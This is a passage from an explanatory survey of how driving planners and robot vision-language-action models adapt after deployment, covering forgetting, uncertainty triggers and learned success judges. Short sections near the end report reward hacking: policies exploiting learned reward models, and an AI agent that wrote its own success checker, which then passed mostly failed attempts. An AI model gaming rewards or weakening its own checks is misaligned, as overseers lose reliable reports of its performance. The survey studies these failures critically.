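Independent errors partly cancel out. If the steering turns slightly too far left at one step, the next error is as likely to correct it as to make it worse. Correlated errors persist in one direction long enough to move the car. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the steering-rate error is 0.3 radians per second for independent noise, while for correlated noise it settles at about 0.15. But over four seconds, at ten steps per second and with no correction, independent noise would typically turn the steering by about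 11 degrees and correlated noise by about 16.

Errors of this size produce the state drift described earlier. In one example, correlated noise made Diffusion Planner drift from the lane's centre over several seconds until it crossed into oncoming traffic. The table gives average scores at the strongest noise setting, with replayed traffic.

| | Val14, no noise | Val14, independent | Val14, correlated | New cities, no noise | New cities, correlated |
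|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

The evidence for CaRL is much stronger under correlated noise. Its score on Val14 fell by 7 points, while the imitation planners' scores fell by 29 to 42, even though they had been trained with artificially disturbed positions. Training a planner to drive with its own errors apparently helps it handle new ones better. However, the noise is a stress test and does not reproduce any particular vehicle's errors.

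Correlated noise lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 41% on Val14 but by 20% in the new cities, and the other planners show the same pattern. These scores suggest that noise does less harm in new cities, although Canevaro and colleagues, who reported them, say that it compounds the difficulty. If a car is already stuck, noise can't lower its score much further.

### Training on the new city without forgetting the old one

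None of these planners learned anything from the new cities. The obvious remedy is to collect some driving data there and continue training. *LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects planners, mainly ones that predict where other road users will go, score possible paths and choose one that scores well.

Their method, LoRD, adds a *low-rank residual decoder*. In the original network, an encoder compresses the scene into a list of numbers z, and a decoder f turns z into predictions or cost weights. LoRD adds a correction:

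new output = f(z) + BAz.

A and B are small matrices. If z has 256 numbers and the output has 64, a full correction matrix would need 16,384 weights. If A first reduces z to 4 numbers and B expands those 4 to 64, the two matrices need only 1,280. Such a correction can express only simple changes, which suits a new city where most driving habits stay the same. The correction is zero at the start of training, so it initially leaves the original planner's output unchanged.

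In the main experiments, however, Diehl and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, including its original weights, together with the correction. Unlike with ReDRAW, removing the correction afterwards would therefore not restore the old planner.

The other part of the method, *multi-task fine-tuning*, replays data from the old locations. Diehl and colleagues tested both parts on German motorway recordings, using six locations as the old domain and a seventh as the new one. The table shows the error in predicted final positions, in metres. The old-location figures are calculated from the averages they report.

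| | New location | Old locations |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.12 | 2.90 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRD | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| Fine-tuning on mixed data | 2.08 | 2.22 |
| LoRD and mixed data | 2.07 | 1.95 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error at the new location by 17% but raised it by almost half at the old ones. With LoRD and mixed data, the planner improved at the new location with no measurable rise in error at the old ones. Diehl and colleagues report that forgetting fell by up to 23.33%, although these figures imply about a third. Mixing in old data helped more than LoRD, and the best mix was one part old data to four parts new.

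The closed-loop results are less encouraging than these open-loop ones. Diehl and colleagues also moved a planner from Boston and Pittsburgh to Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Fine-tuning cut its average open-loop error there from 3.32 to 2.53 metres, but its closed-loop score, measured when the planner drove, fell.

| | Singapore, replayed | Singapore, IDM traffic | US cities, replayed | US cities, IDM traffic |
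|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.740 | 0.705 | 0.776 | 0.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.555 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuning with regularization | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.586 |
| LoRD with regularization | 0.759 | 0.764 | 0.697 | 0.626 |

The Singapore recordings contained fewer vehicles, and those vehicles were farther away. Diehl and colleagues suspect that in such light traffic a model can predict the car's path from its past motion, and so learns to ignore other vehicles. To counter this, they hid the car's history in some training examples and added rewards for making progress and avoiding collisions. These two changes are labeled "regularization" in the table.

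LoRD improved driving in the new domain by a reported 9.93% over standard fine-tuning. This matches the rise in score from 0.695 to 0.764 with IDM traffic, which includes the benefit of regularization. Compared with fine-tuning that used the same regularization, LoRD's gain was 8.8%. The adapted planner still drove worse in the US cities than it did before adapting. Each closed-loop score is an average over only 80 scenarios, so one scenario changing from complete failure to a perfect score raises it by more than 0.01.

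### Asking for help when unsure

Fine-tuning for Singapore requires driving data already collected there. A car that adapts as it drives needs a way to detect that conditions are unfamiliar. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models on the same human driving and treated disagreement among them as a warning that conditions were unfamiliar.

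Each model estimates how likely a human would be to follow a given path. Suppose three models give one path log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −9, and another path −3, −3 and −4. A planner using only the first model would choose the first path. *Robust imitative planning* can score each path by its lowest log-likelihood, here −9 and −4, so it chooses the second. The variance in the models' log-likelihoods, about 14 for the first path and 0.2 for the second, measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

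Filos and colleagues trained the models in one CARLA town and tested them on roads unlike any in it. At roundabouts, the pessimistic version succeeded in 42% of runs, compared with 20% for a single model of the same kind. The variance also helped predict crashes four seconds in advance.

The adaptive version hands control to an expert when the variance passes a threshold, then trains on what the expert did. This resembles DAgger, but the system requests expert input only when uncertainty is high. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method is prone to catastrophic forgetting, which they did not try to solve.

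### Learning from the next moment of traffic

An expert is not always available. Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoPSF*, describe a method that gets its corrections from the car's own sensors. It applies to planners that propose several paths with a probability p for each:

1. The program calculates the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the planner has no clear favourite. Six equally likely paths give an entropy of 1.79, and the program updates the model only above 1.778.
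2. It picks the 35 road users that most influenced the plan, according to the network's attention weights.
3. It compares the model's prediction of where each of them would be at the next moment with where the sensors then detect them, ignoring detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less.
4. It adds up the errors and adjusts the model slightly to reduce them.

Jin and colleagues trained a planner in Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston, then did the reverse. Online adaptation reduced the planner's average distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.86 metres in Boston and from 1.20 to 1.18 metres in Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have hit something fell from 0.20% to 0.18% in Boston and from 0.38% to 0.34% in Singapore. These gains are small. The tests were also open-loop, meaning the car in the recording never followed the adapted plans, so they do not show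 whether it would have driven better.

When Jin and colleagues removed the confidence filter, the collision rate rose from 0.177% to 0.548% and object detection almost stopped working. The model was correcting its predictions to match its own bad detections, and the updates then made the detections worse. This feedback loop from self-generated data can begin within a single drive. The entropy trigger mattered much less, since updating at every moment raised the collision rate only to 0.182%.

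Another approach is to reduce the planner's uncertainty. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) groups candidate paths into five directions and adjusts the network so that its scores favour fewer directions. On navtest, a benchmark that checks four-second plans against recorded traffic, this raised a planner's score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. However, Jin and colleagues found that reducing entropy, a measure of uncertainty, made their planner worse in every setting they tested. In Boston, for example, collisions rose from 0.20% to 0.22%.

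The two groups used different planners and different measures of entropy, which may account for the disagreement. Centaur also chooses its candidate paths partly by their average score across the test set, which a car in a new city would not have. In principle, lowering entropy makes a planner more decisive without giving it evidence about which decision is right, whereas Jin and colleagues' updates compare a prediction with what happened.

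### Finding the part that no longer fits

SimDist always retrained only its dynamics model. In *AdaWM*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that a driving planner sometimes needs its policy retrained instead. When a car that has learned to turn right has to turn left, it may fail because its dynamics model predicts the approaching traffic badly, or because its policy chooses poor actions even though the predictions are good.

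Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the lost performance that has separate terms for errors in the dynamics and in the policy. AdaWM uses a simplified version of it at each step of fine-tuning. It estimates both mismatches as distances between probability distributions, then applies a rule:

- if dynamics mismatch > C × policy mismatch, update the dynamics model
- otherwise, update the policy.

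Both updates change only a small set of weights. Settings of C between 2 and 50 worked reasonably well.

In theory, the policy measure should compare the car's policy with the best policy for the new task, but nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the published algorithm compares the current policy with the one from before fine-tuning. At the first step these are identical, so the measured mismatch is zero and any error in the dynamics model will trigger a dynamics update, even if the policy is the real problem. At later steps, the measure shows how much the policy has changed, which may not match how wrong it is.

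Wang and colleagues trained a planner in CARLA on right turns in moderate traffic, then fine-tuned it for an hour on each new task. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision.

| | Roundabout | Right turn, new town, dense traffic | Left turn, moderate traffic | Left turn, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | 32% | 28% | 35% |
| Policy only | 72% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
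| Dynamics only | 60% | 48% | 68% | 63% |
| Alternating | 52% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| AdaWM | 82% | 66% | 72% | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, since AdaWM beat the better of the two methods that updated only one part by just 3 to 10 points. Which part mattered more depended on the task, with policy-only updates working better at the roundabout and dynamics-only updates working better for left turns. This supports the basic idea of choosing which part to update, even if the measurement is imperfect. The comparison with the driving systems UniAD and VAD, which AdaWM beat by much more, is unfair because those systems were not fine-tuned. For the original right turn, the main results give only the pretrained planner's 68% success rate, so they do not show whether the car could still make that turn after fine-tuning on the new tasks.

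### Confident mistakes

A trigger based on uncertainty works only if the planner's uncertainty is high when its plan is wrong. Suppose all three of Filos and colleagues' models were trained in a country where traffic drives on the right. On an ordinary street in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, each might give the wrong side of the road a log-likelihood of −1. The variance between the models would be zero, so the car would not request help. Models trained on the same data often share gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

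Entropy has the same problem, since a planner that has failed to detect a cyclist may still give one option most of the probability. It can also cause false alarms. At a junction where the car could sensibly wait or go, the planner may give both options equal probability, so entropy is high even though the planner has interpreted the scene correctly.

Mistakes that a planner makes with high confidence also tend to persist. If the trigger catches 80% of the situations in which the planner fails, the expert provides no demonstrations for the other 20%. Training improves the planner where its uncertainty was already high, so the failures the trigger missed become a larger share of all failures.

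Checking predictions against what happens would catch some of these errors. EvoPSF already compares predicted and detected positions, but only when the planner is uncertain. The same comparison could run continuously as a monitor, without changing any weights, and flag a road user who repeatedly moves in ways the model rated as unlikely. It would still miss the cyclist the sensors never detected. A safety driver's takeover is a better signal because the driver's judgement does not depend on the planner's confidence.

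Stopping whenever the planner is unsure also works poorly as a general solution, because a car that barely moves is of little use to its passengers and may endanger the traffic behind it. Sima and colleagues tested a fallback that replaced uncertain plans with a standard safe one. It reduced collisions, but the progress score fell from 86.5 out of 100 to between 8 and 13.

### Testing a planner that keeps changing

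Even a fixed planner needs a lot of testing. If it fails seriously in a fraction p of scenarios, its chance of passing n independent scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit L, testers need about 3/L scenarios without a failure, so a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 scenarios. If a planner passed all 1,182 scenarios in Shift & Drift, testers could conclude only that p is below about 0.25%. Even that conclusion assumes that the scenarios are independent, but some come from overlapping recordings.

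This evidence applies to the version of the planner that was tested. A planner that updates its weights during a drive changes slightly every few seconds, and a thousand cars in different districts would end up with a thousand different planners. Most updates will be harmless, but the confidence filter in EvoPSF shows that one poor setting can make helpful updates harmful. To reproduce what happened in a crash, investigators would also need the exact weights in use at the time.

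Approval rules are written for software released in versions. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to new vehicles in the European Union, requires manufacturers to track software versions and assess whether an update affects an approved system. A manufacturer can do this for a monthly release, but can hardly do it for updates a car makes to its own software while driving. None of the adaptation methods described here has gone through such a process, and all were tested only in simulators or on recorded data.

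Developers can avoid part of the problem by training the planner between drives. The cars collect data, the company trains one new version, and every car receives it after testing. *EvoAD* (2026) fits this pattern more easily than EvoPSF does because it improves in rounds, storing feedback on its earlier paths and using it to refine later ones. On NAVSIM, the framework behind navtest, its score rose from 90.6 in the first round to 93.4 in the fifth, and testers could examine the system after each round. The drawback is that a car that meets an unfamiliar roundabout has to manage with the old planner until the next release.

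The tests before each release would have to include the old cities as well as the new one, because LoRD's best planner for Singapore drove worse in Boston and Pittsburgh. The tests would also have to let the planner drive. Some developers may prefer to run a new version in the background while the approved one controls the car, then compare its plans with what the car or a human driver did. This is safe, but it is still open-loop scoring, even on a real road. The planner that Diehl and colleagues fine-tuned for Singapore would probably have passed such a trial, even though it drove worse, because its paths were closer to the human ones than before fine-tuning.

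## General-purpose robot models that train on their own experience

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "make an espresso", and outputs a short sequence of movements. Unlike a driving planner, which controls one kind of vehicle, a single VLA can learn to fold shirts, assemble boxes and work a coffee machine.

Developers usually start with a vision-language model that has learned from images and text on the internet, then train it to copy recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) does part of a planner's work. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that first writes the next step as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup", then generates joint angles and gripper commands for that step 50 times a second. The text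 corresponds to one action in the household planner's skeleton, and the joint angles replace the motion plan, but the model does not check a motion for collisions before the robot moves.

Physical Intelligence's model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots. Because vision-language-action models (VLAs) like this one learn mainly from demonstrations, they provide less evidence about training in simulation than the earlier planners do, but more about online adaptation. A VLA still has to handle kitchens, cameras and objects that were not in its training data. Retraining it from scratch each time would cost too much, so developers want it to keep learning after deployment.

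### Two studies of forgetting

Two 2026 studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested Physical Intelligence's π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each model learned ten tasks in sequence while replaying 1,000 stored moments from every earlier task, about a fifth of that task's data. Averaged over four sequences, π0's success rate on earlier tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points as it learned later ones, while GR00T's fell by 2.7. Three smaller networks without pretraining lost 13 to 25 points. With only 100 stored moments per task, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points and the smaller networks lost 40 to 50.

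*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used real robots and a newer model, π0.5. The model learned from demonstrations of ten tasks, five for one arm and five for two, including hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt. When it learned the five one-armed tasks one after another without replay, its average score on the first four fell from 99 out of 100 to 18. On the two-armed tasks, the same average fell from 93 to 25. The scores give partial credit, so the final score of 0 for hanging up the cup means the robot no longer even grasped it.

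The table compares the two sets of experiments. For LIBERO, the last two rows cover the two sequences on which the VLAs trained both with and without replay.

| | LIBERO | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Models | π0 and GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 |
| Data | Simulated demonstrations | 300 or 500 real demonstrations per task |
| Sequence | Ten similar tasks | Five tasks for one arm, or five for two |
| Main replay setting, per old task | 1,000 separate moments (about 20%) | Whole demonstrations (5–20%) |
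| Measure | Change in success rate, averaged over all later stages | Change in partial-credit score after the last task |
| Without replay | −56 to −76 points | −69 to −81 points |
| With replay | −8 to +7 points | +1.5 to +1.9 points |

The simulated and real-world results largely agree. In both, the VLAs forgot most of what they had learned when they trained only on new tasks, and very little when they also replayed old data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real data cause more forgetting than earlier simulated tests had reported, but the small losses in those tests came from models with replay. Without replay, the difference in forgetting between simulated and real tasks is fairly small, and part of it may come from how forgetting was measured. The LIBERO figure averages over all later stages, including those just after the model learned a task, when it may not yet have forgotten much.

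Percentages of stored data are also hard to compare. In LIBERO, a buffer holding 0.2% of the data contained ten separate moments per task, and every model forgot almost everything. On the real one-armed tasks, the same percentage amounted to one complete demonstration per task, recorded at 30 frames per second, and the average loss was only 9 points. How often the model trains on old data matters too. When 5% of the training batches came from the buffer, π0.5 lost 21 points on earlier tasks. At 20% it lost nothing, and at 50% it learned new tasks less well.

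Zhu and colleagues raise three objections to the simulated benchmarks. The tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen similar data in pretraining, and researchers often compute the scale of the robot's movements from the whole sequence of tasks before training starts, which gives the model information about future tasks.

The scaling problem can be mistaken for forgetting. Suppose a joint moves by up to 10 degrees in the first task and 40 in the second, and the developers scale each range to between −1 and 1. An output of 0.5 then means 5 degrees in the first task and 20 in the second. If the developers switch to the second scale, the robot will fail at the first task even if the network's outputs have not changed. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scale throughout, which works only if that task covers a wide enough range of movement.

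They also trained π0.5 on all ten tasks, alternating between one-armed and two-armed tasks. With the earlier replay settings, learning a one-armed task damaged the two-armed skills. They raised the share of replayed batches to 30% and replayed two-armed tasks twice as often, after which the average loss was 2.7 points. This is a good result for ten varied tasks on real hardware, but they chose the settings after seeing what went wrong on the same sequence, and a robot in use could not repeat the sequence with better settings.

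A model that scores poorly on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. In the LIBERO experiments, π0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task with 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network usually needed more steps than it had the first time. However, the retraining used all the original demonstrations, so it works only if someone has kept them. Swapping parts between older and newer copies of π0 showed that changes in the vision-language part caused more of the forgetting than changes in the part that generates movements. This resembles the model drift that SimDist avoided by freezing its encoder.

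### Learning from the model's own actions

Both studies used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce recorded actions. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model propose actions and makes the better ones more likely. This approach should disturb old skills less.

Suppose a model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1%. Supervised fine-tuning raises that action's score, the number that softmax turns into a probability, in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for the same action and 0 for any other, the average increase is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the model rarely tries the action. Supervised fine-tuning therefore makes its largest changes where the data differ most from what the model already does, and large changes to shared weights are the most likely to damage other skills. Reinforcement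 learning makes smaller changes in these cases, but it can't teach the model the right action if the model never tries it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, applied this idea without running the robot during training. At each moment in a recorded demonstration, the model proposes eight action chunks. A formula scores each one by comparing it with the demonstrated chunk:

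reward = 0.7 · (matching action codes) + 0.3 · (closeness of the movement) + 0.1 · (valid format).

Training then makes chunks that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A penalty also discourages the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

In LIBERO, the model first learned six tasks together, then four more one at a time. For each new task, it trained on ten demonstrations of that task and five stored demonstrations of each old one. The table shows the average number of points lost on earlier tasks.

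| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Spatial relations | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Goals | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| Long tasks | 17.3 | 12.8 |
| Real robot, four tasks | 18.3 | 6.1 |

The model also learned new tasks better. On the real robot, its success rate just after learning each task averaged 80.0%, compared with 56.3% for supervised fine-tuning.

Both versions replayed old demonstrations, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning can replace replay. The training is also only partly on-policy, because the model proposes its own actions but only in situations that a human demonstrator reached. As a result, it is not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

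Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-OPD*, let the model reach its own situations. A student model attempts a simulated task, and a frozen teacher, which has already mastered the task, gives its probabilities for every possible action at each moment of the attempt. The student's reward for an action is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

This is *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. It resembles DAgger, which normally trains the student on a single correct action. Zhong and colleagues argue that this works badly when the teacher rates several actions about equally. If passing an obstacle on the left is about as good as passing it on the right, the teacher's first choice may keep flipping between them, and the student is trained to copy each flip. If the student is instead trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities, it learns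 to hesitate wherever the teacher does. With the reward above, a student that always goes left receives only a small penalty (log 2, or about 0.69, if the teacher splits its probability evenly), so it can commit to one good option. In a test on one simulated two-armed task, this reward gave the highest and steadiest success rate, and training on single correct actions gave the lowest.

Distillation raised the average success rate of student models first trained on one demonstration per LIBERO task from 48.9% to 87.4%, compared with 93.9% for the teacher. On one set of tasks, distillation took 50 training steps to match the performance that ordinary reinforcement learning reached in about 150.

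To measure forgetting, Zhong and colleagues trained models on some tasks and tested them on four others. As supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the trained tasks, success on two of the others fell almost to zero and success on the remaining two dropped substantially. Distillation and reinforcement learning largely preserved performance on all four. This evidence is useful because the two studies of forgetting did not measure abilities outside the training sequence. But it comes only from simulation. The method also needs a teacher that can already do the job, and one may not exist for a new kitchen.

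On-policy training does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier skills, as the collapse of SimDist's reinforcement-learning baselines showed. Those baselines began as small policies for a single robot, and the LIBERO results suggest that a large pretrained model has more prior learning to draw on. Nobody has separated the effects of on-policy training and large-scale pretraining by varying the source of the training actions while keeping the pretrained model, the new tasks and the overall size of the update the same.

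### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Distillation requires a teacher, but a robot can also learn from the results of its own attempts. The most impressive published example is RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used to improve Physical Intelligence's model on real robots. One round works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, a person takes over to correct a mistake.
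2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish.
4. The program uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold.
5. The VLA trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input.

The reward is −1 for each step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. An action's *advantage* is the reward over the next few steps, plus the value predicted after those steps, minus the value predicted at the start. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 20 more steps, a value of −20. Five steps later it predicts 12. The advantage is −5 − 12 + 20 = 3, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If it had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 60 steps, the advantage would have been −45.

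During training, the VLA receives these labels as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Actions from human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is in use, the model always receives the positive label, so it can learn from failures without imitating them, much as SimDist's world model learned from clumsy actions that its base policy never copied.

Amin and colleagues ran two rounds on several tasks. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts per round without corrections. For cardboard boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Adding the robots' own experience more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test, a robot had to fold one shirt with the collar facing up,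 and after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time.

The robots also ran for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and others assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. These demonstrations are better evidence of practical reliability than short laboratory trials, but the success rates come from controlled tests.

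The improvement took a lot of human work. For the boxes alone, people had to label 1,920 attempts, reset the scene and supervise the 720 attempts that allowed corrections. Progress was also uneven. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

Each round starts from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's model. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift. Only the data carry over between rounds, so any damage to the weights is discarded when a round ends. Errors in the data can still accumulate, for example if a wrong success label stays in the dataset.

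The robot used a separate copy of the model to learn each task, so forgetting was less of a concern than it would be for one model that learns all the tasks in turn. The results do not show whether the copy trained to make espresso could still fold a shirt.

### Practice without human labels

FIND, the system from *Find Something You Can't Do*, chooses its own practice tasks and removes most of the labelling and resetting. Its arm practises eight tasks that form four reversible pairs, such as putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out. Each attempt starts from the scene the previous one left. FIND weights each task by its recent failure rate, with a small minimum weight. A task with a 40% success rate therefore gets six times as much practice as one with a 90% rate, provided that both are possible in the current scene.

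The system freezes π0.5 and trains a small network to adjust its actions, similar to how ReDRAW adapted its dynamics model. The adjustments are limited in size, and the robot uses one only when a learned value estimate predicts that it will help. Because π0.5 itself doesn't change, its original skills remain available even if the training goes wrong.

A general-purpose AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges every attempt by comparing images taken before and after it. Its judgments matched human labels on all 100 pairs in a test, and four other models scored 95 to 98. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed help 30 times, usually because it had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

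The robot's final success rate, as scored by the judge, averaged 70.4% over five runs, encouragingly close to the 71.9% from the human assessments mentioned earlier. But the judge's correct judgements on 100 pairs are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, by the same rule that applied to the driving tests. More importantly, that accuracy may not hold once the robot starts training on the judge's judgements.

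### Wrong judges

A *learned success judge* is a model that decides from images whether a robot has done its task. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), such judges tend to accept failures as successes in studies that report the direction of their errors. Their verdicts can also depend on how the instruction is worded. On one benchmark of real robot recordings, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict on the same attempt in 15% of cases when only the instruction's vocabulary changed, and in 30% when the rewording changed the point of view.

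A judge that works well for a robot that usually succeeds can be unsuitable for training one that usually fails. Suppose the judge accepts every success and 10% of failures, and the robot trains only on accepted attempts. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, about 1% of its new training data are failures that the judge accepted. If it succeeds 20% of the time, about 29% are.

A failure does the most harm when the judge always accepts it as a success. Suppose a robot opens the requested drawer in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong one in 14%, and otherwise opens nothing. The judge accepts any attempt that opens a drawer. If the robot learns to copy the accepted attempts perfectly, it will open the right drawer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time. Both rates have more than tripled, but developers who see the higher success rate may not notice the increase in wrong openings.

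Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found this pattern in a real training method. They started with a policy that had almost exactly those rates and trained it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a learned model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When the simulator supplied the true result as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row.

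| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True result from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of those failures, the robot achieves almost nothing. When the robot fails by choosing the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

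Luo and colleagues explain the effect with the rule that an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common if it outscores the many attempts in which nothing opens, even if it scores lower than opening the right one. Developers can check for this before training by running the starting policy and scoring each kind of failure separately. The rule's predictions held in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it. The corrected images in the table come from rendering each attempt again with the unrequested objects back in place, so that moving the wrong drawer doesn't raise the score. This is easy in a simulator but would be harder with a real camera.

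Other failures are more extreme. In an experiment from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a vision-language model but never completed the task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated system in which an AI agent wrote and saved its own success checker. The checker passed 699 later attempts, 91% of which had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

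In FIND, if a failed attempt were recorded as a success, the robot would learn from the bad attempt. It would also practise the task less, because the task's recorded success rate would rise.

### Failures that become harder to see

As a robot's controller improves with training, a model that judges its attempts can become less reliable, even if the training doesn't use that model's judgments. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, studied a simulated arm placing a cube in a tray. The controller learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, while a vision-language model judged the attempts through a low front camera. In one common failure, the arm held the cube over the tray without letting go.

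Learning raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and cut these hovering failures from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers as successes, up from 31.1%. More of them were now below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

The robot still improved greatly overall, with undetected hovers falling from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. The accepted share also rose to 41.4% when the controller learned from every attempt, good or bad, so part of the shift came from how the program refitted the controller. The test used a scripted controller and one simulated task, so the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to a VLA, though the reason for it probably does. Training removes the failures that are easiest to correct, and those that remain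 may be hard to detect. If they are, a robot that trains on the judge's verdicts would treat a growing share of its remaining errors as successes.

A natural precaution is to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, using recent attempts instead of the ones that first established its accuracy. Guan and colleagues recommend including cases near the boundary of success and reporting missed failures both per attempt and as a share of all failures. A second camera angle might also have revealed the gap under the cube.

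### Narrowing

Even when every attempt is judged correctly, training only on successes can leave a robot with fewer ways of doing a task. Suppose a robot picks up cups with two grasps, using each half the time. Gripping from above works in 90% of attempts and gripping from the side in 60%. If the robot copies the mix of grasps among its successes in each round of training, the ratio of top grasps to side grasps grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. The robot uses the side grasp 12% of the time after five rounds and 1.7% after ten.

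On the counter, this raises the success rate from 75% to over 89%. But if the owner then moves the cups to a low shelf where only the side grasp fits, the robot will rarely try that grasp, because it has practised for a long time in one setting. Data starvation may then stop it from learning, as it did the household planner. A VLA can avoid this if its data include both places, because it takes images of the scene as input and can learn a different grasp for each place.

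RECAP keeps the failures, so there is still a record that the robot tried the side grasp and of how each attempt turned out. This doesn't fully prevent narrowing, because the robot always acts on the positive label. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy, relying on chance variation and human corrections to find new solutions. That is reasonable when the robot starts out fairly competent, as theirs did.

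### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define *model collapse* as a process in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and reflects the original data less accurately. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the cycle. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive text with little connection to the original.

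Models trained on the outputs of earlier models can lose rare behaviours, mainly because each trains on a limited sample. If a model shows some behaviour 2% of the time and the next model trains on 100 of its outputs, there is a 13% chance that none of them contains the behaviour. The loss is then permanent, because later models have no examples to learn from. Every generation risks losing more behaviours this way. Limits on what a network can represent and imperfect training add further errors.

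Keeping some of the original data helps considerably. In the Wikipedia experiment, performance declined only slightly when each new model also trained on a random tenth of the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the earlier data. For linear regression, the researchers proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first-generation value. This is because the nth dataset is only 1/n of the total, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6.

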